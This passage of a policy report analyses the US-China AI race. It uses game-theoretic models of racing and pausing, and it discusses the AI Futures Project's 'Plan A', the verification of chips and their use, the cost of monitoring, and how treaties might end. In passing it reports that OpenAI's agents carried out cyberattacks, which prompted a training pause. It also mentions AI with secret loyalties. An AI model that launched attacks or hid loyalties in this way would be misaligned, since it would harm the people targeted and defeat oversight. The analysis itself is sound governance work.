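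Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave a more specific reason for staying ahead. In an interview on 20 November, reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he argued that American labs had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models being used in cyberattacks. This is a better argument than the slogan because a defender with stronger AI may find and fix software flaws before an attacker uses them. However, it would only justify a lead in defensive tools, and Bessent did not say how large the lead had to be. OpenAI's agents had also shown that an attack could come from an American lab.

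Amodei accepts part of the government's case. He wrote that a company that refuses to build AI may leave it "in the hands of authoritarian powers". Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States cannot stop while China continues, but finds the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks which capabilities the lead would be in, how long it would last, and how a slightly better model would lead to military domination when factories, energy and alliances also matter. He also sees no reason to assume that the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to outweigh those factors.

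The Chinese response that Romero quotes came from Global Times, a newspaper owned by the Communist Party. It described the call for a slowdown as an attempt "to curb China's AI development through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies" and to exclude China from the global governance of AI. Romero also attributes the phrase "Cold War playbook" to Xi Jinping. That would be an unusually direct reply from a Chinese leader to a company's essay, so the phrase may well have come from a spokesman or a newspaper.

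Global Times had a point about the essay. Amodei wanted the democracies to agree among themselves first, take chips away from China in the meantime, and bring Beijing in at the end. A Chinese official could reasonably conclude that the Americans would slow down only as far as their lead allowed, while China would slow down because it had no chips. The tighter chip rule Washington issued on 16 November can only have strengthened that impression.

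But Global Times was rejecting a slowdown on American terms. Its objections are weak evidence of whether China would accept one that it had helped write and that bound both countries equally. A country that wanted to race regardless would probably have made the same complaint, though, because accusing the United States of containment has no downside and appeals to the developing countries that China is courting through WAICO.

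### What the two governments have agreed

Trump and Xi met in Washington for three days in late September. On 26 September both governments announced that they would set up a channel for handling incidents involving AI and speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

The United States and China agreed to hold talks on AI, which the Americans call a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and the Chinese statement calls the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026). The White House said that the two leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI in general.

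An incident channel could prevent a war by giving one government a quick way to tell the other that an attack came from an out-of-control AI system. It does nothing to slow the race. Two countries that both preferred racing would still want a channel, because neither gains from a war over a misunderstanding. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis, and went on building missiles. The channel is therefore weak evidence of which game the two governments are in, though it suggests that both take AI accidents seriously enough to prepare for them.

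Three days later Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, although Trump called it morally binding. An auditor could do some of the work of Amodei's embedded evaluators, but the companies did not agree to limit how fast they develop AI, which was the purpose of his second step. China is not involved in the accord.

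The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, at a summit of Asian and Pacific countries. Bessent said the next day that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. So far this rests on the American account. Bessent first said that the agreement covered "any military decisions", but later said that no "major military operation" should start without human involvement. The second version would let a drone choose its own target as long as a person had ordered the operation, which the first would not allow.

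Biden and Xi had agreed in November 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, so the Shenzhen agreement seems to extend an existing idea to other weapons. Neither side could easily check whether the other was complying, because an officer who approves whatever the computer recommends looks the same from outside as one who thinks it over. The agreement restricts how armed forces use AI but leaves both countries free to develop it as fast as they can. Bessent himself said that the agreement had "nothing to do with competition".

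Trump and Xi are due to meet once more this year, at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Tariffs are the main issue left unresolved from Shenzhen, according to AsiaOne. Bessent said he was approaching the meeting with "a very realistic point of view".

### A trap or a deadlock

Trump's statements fit a deadlock, in which he would reject even a guaranteed joint slowdown. But that preference depends on his beliefs that the United States will win and that the dangers are imaginary, and on what a slowdown would do to the American lead. The RAND example makes this easier to see. First place is worth 100 points, second place is worth 20, and *c* is the expected harm from racing. Suppose Washington believes that it has a 70% chance of winning an open race:

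| | Value to Washington | Value to Beijing if it expects a 30% chance | Value to Beijing if it expects a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both race | 76 − *c* | 44 − *c* | 60 − *c* |
| Both slow down and have even odds | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Both slow down and the American lead remains | 76 | 44 | 44 |

Washington would reject a slowdown that gave both countries even odds unless *c* was above 16, but it should accept one that preserved its lead if it thought racing was even slightly dangerous. So the feature of Amodei's plan that offends Global Times, its preservation of the American lead, may be the only one that could make a slowdown acceptable in Washington. Beijing should accept such a slowdown too if it agreed that it was behind and likely to stay there. If it expected to catch up, it would refuse unless *c* was above 16. Katō Tomosaburō made a similar calculation about the naval ratio in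 1922.

These numbers show only whether each side would prefer a joint slowdown. Either might still cheat once it had one.

There is less evidence about Beijing. Its emphasis on adoption suggests that it might lose fairly little by giving up a race to AGI, but its officials may expect China's position to strengthen as its chips improve. If so, they have little reason to freeze that position now.

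A trap is more plausible among the companies. Several of them have asked for limits that would bind themselves, as a fish farmer would if he wanted everyone to run a filter. Such requests are easy to make, but OpenAI also made a real sacrifice by pausing some of its own training after its agents' attacks. The companies cannot easily escape on their own, because Amodei's second step may break competition law unless the government allows it. Trump could remove that obstacle without any concession from China. He would be more likely to do so if he thought American companies could slow down without losing their lead, but so far he has shown no sign of thinking that.

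Neither government seems to have said publicly that it would slow down if it had proof that the other was doing so. Such an offer would bind a country only if its rival accepted, and the answer would be better evidence of the rival's preferences than anything either government has said about winning. Making the offer could still hurt a government at home, where opponents would call it weakness. The offer would also be hard to take seriously until the two governments had some idea of what would count as proof.

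## A verified pause between the United States and China

A government that offered a joint slowdown would have to say what proof it wanted and what it would show in return. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group whose scenario supplied the 75% risk in Gan's model of racing labs, has worked this out in unusual detail in *AI 2040: Plan A*, usually shortened to Plan A. The proposal came out in July 2026, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). The group presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction.

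### What Plan A involves

In Plan A, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence. Their companies keep training stronger models in the early 2030s, but only in data centres that both governments can audit, and only up to a capability limit that the governments raise together. In 2035 the two countries pause development with AI at the level of the best human experts. During the pause, researchers use this AI to help them work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably do what people want. Development restarts in 2040, and superintelligence arrives that year instead of in 2030.

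Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, described four principles in an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026). Governments should buy time, make companies publish their AI research (though not their customers' conversations), and let other companies and countries catch up. Governments should also keep the build-up reversible by destroying the new data centres if the deal collapses.

The agreement depends on controlling chips. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of Plan A, describes the process in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). Both governments would declare the chips they have, and sales records would help find the rest. The AI Futures Project estimates that the governments could trace 98.5% of existing chips. Auditors would watch the few factories that can make new ones. The governments would then move almost all of them to licensed data centres, where each side could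 inspect the other's chips.

Alexander thinks China might agree partly because it is behind, so an enforced tie would improve its position. The tie makes Plan A harder for Washington to accept than Amodei's September proposal, which kept the American lead. In the previous section's example, a United States that expected a 70% chance of winning would accept even odds only if racing harmed it by more than 16 points. Plan A assumes that a series of alarming incidents has persuaded an American president that racing is at least that dangerous.

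Kokotajlo's team puts the chance of something like Plan A happening at 5% to 20%. If it happened, he would still expect roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe. He now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it, because Chinese progress relies so much on American progress that slowing American companies would slow China too.

### What inspectors could detect today

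The UN advisory brief *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) calls computing power one of the most promising things to check, because the most capable AI cannot do without it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) concludes that inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately if governments let them into the data centres. The United States and the Soviet Union allowed similar access under a 1987 treaty on nuclear missiles. American inspectors watched the gates of a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk, and Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah.

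It is much harder to find out what the chips are doing:

| What a country might have to prove | Could inspectors check it today? |
|---|---|
| A declared data centre has the number of chips its owner reported | Yes, if they can go inside |
| The chips stay there | Yes, with cameras and repeat visits |
| There is no huge undeclared data centre | Probably, from satellite images, electricity use and sales records |
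| There is no small undeclared data centre | No |
| The chips only run approved models for customers | Not reliably |
| Nobody is inventing better algorithms in secret | No |

*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) lists the difficulty of proving a negative among the main obstacles. Even if a country shows inspectors every chip it has declared, it can't prove that it has no others. Smuggling makes this worse because sales records trace chips only to the last honest buyer.

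Inspectors might be able to tell training from ordinary use by how much data the chips exchange. During training, thousands of chips send each other enormous sets of corrections to the model, whereas a chatbot's answers contain very little data. If inspectors limited each rack of chips to 10 megabytes a second, sending one full set of corrections for a model with a trillion parameters, at one byte per parameter, would take more than a day. However, researchers keep finding ways to train with less communication. Training also increasingly includes long periods in which a model generates answers and learns from the good ones, which looks a lot like serving customers.

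Inspectors could also record a data centre's traffic and rerun a random sample of the computations to see whether an approved model gives the same output. If they reran one computation in a thousand, they would have a better than 99% chance of catching a cheater who ran 5,000 forbidden ones. They could regularly erase the chips' memory as well, so that secret training could not build up over weeks. In an initial test, the engineering company Amodo Design needed about 24 hours to erase one rack in a way that an outsider could verify, which is too slow for a busy data centre.

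Alexander expects monitoring equipment to be ready in one to two years. He has recommended grants to organisations developing it, so he knows the field but has some stake in its success. Kokotajlo's team estimates that the first equipment would cost less than $10 billion and add 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new data centre. If that is right, money will not be the main obstacle.

The choice of rules also depends on what inspectors can check. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* expresses doubt that verifying only totals, such as the computing power used to train a model, would be enough. An agreement in 2027 might therefore have to be limited to counting chips, while one in 2029 could perhaps regulate their use.

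### When two developers would pace themselves

Verification is only worthwhile if both sides would rather hold back than race. Fudenberg and Koh work out when this is true for two firms that choose how fast to develop, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). A safety level, roughly the state of alignment research, rises steadily in the background. There is no danger while both firms stay at or below it. Once either firm goes above it, a disaster can happen at any time and would permanently end both firms' profits.

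The model uses these quantities:

- *g* is the speed at which safety improves, as a fraction of full development speed.
- α is how much a firm's profits grow for each unit of capability it adds.
- β is how much they shrink for each unit its rival adds. It is smaller than α, so profits grow when both firms advance together.
- λ is the yearly risk of disaster while capability is above the safety level. In the simplest version it is constant.

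Two firms that pace themselves advance exactly as fast as safety does, so their profits grow at a rate of *g*(α − β). Two racing firms' profits grow at α − β, but each year they risk losing everything, which has the same effect on their value as lowering growth by λ. Joint pacing therefore pays more than joint racing if

λ > (1 − *g*)(α − β).

Suppose safety improves at half its full speed, so *g* is 0.5, and α − β is 0.10. Profits then grow by 5% a year with pacing and 10% with racing, so pacing is more profitable if the yearly risk is above 5%.

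A firm whose rival races regardless has more to lose by slowing down, because its own capability falls behind while its rival's does not slow at all. Universal racing therefore stops being stable only at a higher risk, (1 − *g*)α. If α is 0.20 and β is 0.10, that is 10% a year:

| Yearly risk | What is stable |
|---|---|
| Below 5% | Racing, but not lasting joint pacing |
| 5% to 10% | Both racing and pacing |
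| Above 10% | Pacing, but not universal racing |

Whenever both firms would earn more by pacing, pacing is also an equilibrium. Below 5%, both earn more by racing, so they race, which this report calls a deadlock. Between 5% and 10%, they are in a coordination game, so each needs only enough confidence that the other will pace. This result depends on each firm seeing immediately when the other speeds up.

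Companies can keep a new model secret for months before releasing it. Fudenberg and Koh represent this with a delay, *L*, between building a capability and releasing it. A cheater can race for that long before its rival notices, and the lead it gains is permanent if both then race. If the delay is too long, joint pacing is no longer an equilibrium, even though both firms would earn more from it, and the coordination game becomes a trap again.

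Their formulas show how much secrecy there can be before pacing breaks down, and how long two equally capable firms already above the safety level would be willing to pause while safety caught up. These figures use the same values as before and assume that firms discount future profits by 15% a year.

| Yearly risk | Longest delay that joint pacing survives | Longest pause both firms would accept |
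|---|---|---|
| 5.5% | 12 months | 6 months |
| 6% | 26 months | 11 months |
| 7% | 56 months | 20 months |

Companies usually release models within a year of building them, so ordinary commercial secrecy would matter mainly when the risk is barely high enough to justify pacing. The limit on how long firms are willing to pause may be a bigger problem. If AI is already far ahead of safety, they would rather accept the risk than wait years for safety to catch up, so an agreement becomes less attractive to them the longer they put it off.

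The model describes firms that maximise profits, though Fudenberg and Koh think the results might also apply to the United States and China. In a disaster, the firms lose only their future profits. A government that also cared about its citizens' lives would pace at a lower risk. But profits in the model rise smoothly with capability, with no sudden gain for reaching a particular level first. A government that expected such a gain, in the form of a decisive strategic advantage, would be harder to restrain.

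### Why a pause gets harder to keep

Plan A's pause would last five years, and chips would keep accumulating during that time. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) shows that the more chips a country has when it secretly restarts, the less time the other country has to discover this and respond before being overtaken.

In Gan's example, the follower is six months behind when both countries stop. It would need 12 months to catch up with a leader that stayed paused, because most of its progress comes from copying the leader, and there is less left to copy as the gap closes. But the number of chips doubles every six months, so the catch-up time shrinks during the pause even though the visible gap between the countries stays the same. A follower that secretly restarted after one year would need only 8.6 months, and after two years it would need 5.7.

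Gan then calculates whether the countries could afford enough monitoring. Mutual restraint is worth 2.5 points to each country and an open race is worth 1. A country that cheats without an answer from its rival gets 3.2, while one that waits as its rival advances gets 0.6. If the rival discovers the cheating in time, it restarts and both countries get 1. A country with a chance *p* of facing that response prefers to keep the agreement if

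2.5 ≥ 1 × *p* + 3.2 × (1 − *p*),

which comes to *p* ≥ 32%. Inspectors therefore don't need to be especially good at catching cheaters. But as the time for a response shrinks, they have to work faster to keep the same chance of success, and that costs more. Each country gains only 1.5 points from the agreement and won't spend more than that on monitoring. In the example, the cost reaches this limit when the follower could catch up in 6.9 months, which happens 18.9 months into the pause.

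| Change to the example | Last month in which the agreement holds |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Both countries also do the same amount of safety research, and can verify it | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | It never starts |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Chips double every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower has as many chips as the leader and doesn't rely on copying | It never starts |

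Matched safety research makes the agreement more valuable to both countries, so they are less tempted to cheat and more willing to pay for inspectors. A more equal China may not be easier to bargain with, since it would also be able to catch up faster (see the last row).

Gan's dates are illustrations, not forecasts. *Agreements Have a Clock* is a working paper by one economist, who used an AI model to derive and check the algebra and then checked the output himself. He chose the payoffs and the cost of monitoring, and says there is no evidence on how much countries value survival and control. The 6-month lead and 12-month catch-up time come from the AI Futures Project, so the example doesn't independently support Kokotajlo's belief that China mostly progresses by copying. The finding that a secret restart gets faster as chips accumulate is more reliable than the dates.

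A 32% chance of detection would also frighten many governments, because a country that cheated would still go undetected 68% of the time. At the start of the pause, a 90% chance of detection would take about three and a half times as much monitoring as either country in the example would pay for. But if monitoring is as cheap as Kokotajlo's team expects, the budget may not be the limit. Gan leaves out the harm of exposing secrets to inspectors, which could be much larger than the expense of monitoring.

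In Gan's model, greater danger can make a pause harder to enforce. Under the AI Futures Project's own risk estimates, a race at the start of the pause is so deadly that a leader who discovered cheating would rather keep waiting than join in, so its threat to restart is not believable. The threat becomes believable after about six months of safety research, and the agreement holds only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, greater danger always favours pacing because a firm that races fears the disaster it might cause. Gan instead assumes that the prize tempts countries to cheat despite the danger, so only the other side's response can stop them.

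Kokotajlo's fourth principle addresses the growing number of chips. If both countries destroyed the data centres they had built since the agreement, a new race would start from roughly where the old one stopped. To assure each side of this, Plan A would keep these data centres deliberately vulnerable. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that this vulnerability could tempt a government to strike first or to act on a false alarm. Unlike nuclear missiles on submarines, the data centres could not survive an attack, so a worried government would have to use them before losing them. The countries could avoid the problem by not adding chips during the pause, but they would then give up much of the economic growth that makes Plan A attractive.

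### Trading technology for restraint

Eoghan Stafford and Robert Trager proposed a different bargain in *The IAEA Solution* (2022), named after the International Atomic Energy Agency. The leading country shares its technology, and in return the laggard stops trying to develop its own. The leader can then take its time because no one is trying to catch up.

The RAND payoffs can illustrate why both might accept. If racing costs each country 10 points and the United States has a 70% chance of winning an open race, it can expect 66 points and China 34. If China stays out, the United States gets the 100 points for first place and China gets the 20 for second. The United States could then give China anything between 14 and 34 points' worth of technology, and both would be better off than in a race. (This assumes that each point China receives costs the United States one.)

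Nuclear history shows a weakness of such deals. Canada supplied India with a research reactor for peaceful use, and India used plutonium from it in its first nuclear test in 1974. A laggard that receives AI technology could use it to rejoin the race. The leader could also stop sharing once the laggard had fallen too far behind to object. Sharing access to models that run in the leader's data centres is safer for the leader than sharing the models themselves, because the leader can cut off access. The laggard would value this access less for the same reason.

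Plan A goes further than Stafford and Trager by having both countries develop AI and publish their research, so China would not have to depend on American goodwill. But the United States could not take back published research if China broke the agreement, so it would have to trust the inspectors before publishing.

### How an agreement should end

Most proposals for a pause assume that it will eventually end. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) looked at treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, the climate and the ozone layer, and found that none listed criteria for ending the treaty once it had achieved its purpose. Their provisions on ending mostly covered what happens when a country wants to leave early. A ban on biological weapons doesn't need such criteria because it is meant to be permanent, but countries that pause AI development to make it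 safe will need to know when they can resume.

Finke considers an agreement that limits the computing power developers may use to train a model and raises the limit in steps. A council of experts could decide on each step by judging whether AI has become safe enough, but governments might disagree with the council about which dangers matter, or might not want outsiders to make such an important decision for them. A fixed end date is easier to verify, but developers who expected the limits to expire could spend the last year preparing to race.

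Finke recommends combining the two. The agreement would run for a fixed period, and an organisation founded at the start would work out the conditions for relaxing it. Countries could also withdraw in extraordinary circumstances, such as a country outside the agreement catching up. He suggests four months' notice because developers have built a large data centre in as little as four months. Longer notice could leave members unable to respond in time.

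Four months' notice is short compared with the two years Japan had to give before leaving the naval treaty, and it would make leaving the pause easier. In Gan's example, though, even a follower that restarted two years into the pause would need more than five months to catch up. A leader that received open notice could restart before then, and only a secret restart would take it by surprise.

Plan A allows the pause to continue past 2040 if alignment is still unsolved, but Alexander gives several reasons not to let it drag on. The agreement could collapse over an unrelated quarrel, much as Russia suspended the New START nuclear treaty during the war in Ukraine. Anyone using hidden chips would also have more time to produce something dangerous. The post *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that Plan A has no procedure for making decisions. The plan explains in detail how the governments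 would monitor computers, but governments with perfect information could still disagree about whether to raise the capability limit. Finke's organisation could propose conditions but could not make the governments accept them.

### Objections and replies

A country that let foreign inspectors into its data centres might reveal weaknesses to hackers or methods to competitors. *Verification for International AI Governance* treats this conflict between transparency and security as a central difficulty. Engineers hope to reduce it with cryptographic proofs that a computation followed the rules, which would not reveal the model. Such proofs can currently take a million times as much computing as the original task, so inspectors could demand them only for a tiny random sample of computations. Plan A proposes the simpler solution of publishing the research so that there is less to steal, but companies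 would lose trade secrets and the rule would be hard to apply to military systems.

Many countries would remain outside an agreement between Washington and Beijing. Alexander replies that no other country could do much with advanced AI on its own, and that the two powers would offer the rest access to AI and a share of the wealth if they followed the rules. Finke also expects members to put pressure on outsiders. But the two powers need some of these countries to cooperate. Taiwan makes most of the best chips, and Plan A would have Chinese auditors inspecting its factories. Taiwan's government has obvious reasons to refuse, since China claims the island as its own territory. Friedman complains that Plan A treats such countries as convenient locations rather than as states with their own interests.

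Better algorithms could make chip limits obsolete. The AI Futures Project calculates that a secret project using the missing 1.5% of chips would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage, but that estimate depends on how fast the project's algorithms improve. Suppose building a dangerous system with today's algorithms would take all of a country's chips. If algorithms continued to cut the computing required by a factor of three a year, a project with 1.5% of the chips could build the system in under four years. It would take ten years only if the factor were about 1.5. Publishing all research could speed up the secret project by giving it everyone else's discoveries.

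Algorithms will probably improve more slowly if researchers have fewer chips for experiments and the agreement discourages the riskiest work. Plan A would get more of its progress from extra chips and less from better algorithms, partly to avoid helping a secret project. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would restrict dangerous research as well as the size of training runs. But inspectors can't see research done on a whiteboard, so they would have to rely partly on interviews and whistleblowers. An insider can take many years to come forward, as happened with Soviet biological weapons.

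Critics also fear that enforcing the rules would give governments too much power. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* argues that the rules would cover specialised chips that cost about $40,000 each, not phones or laptops. Joining hundreds of ordinary chips is a poor substitute because they exchange data too slowly. Kokotajlo adds that Plan A has no world regulator. Each country would regulate its own companies, and published research would make it harder for a company or a president to build an AI with secret loyalties.

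This is convincing as long as dangerous AI requires a large data centre. If better algorithms eventually let someone build it with a few racks of chips, governments would have to search far more places. Alexander acknowledges that stopping progress altogether could require measures that look authoritarian, which is one of his reasons for wanting to finish the job within a decade or two.
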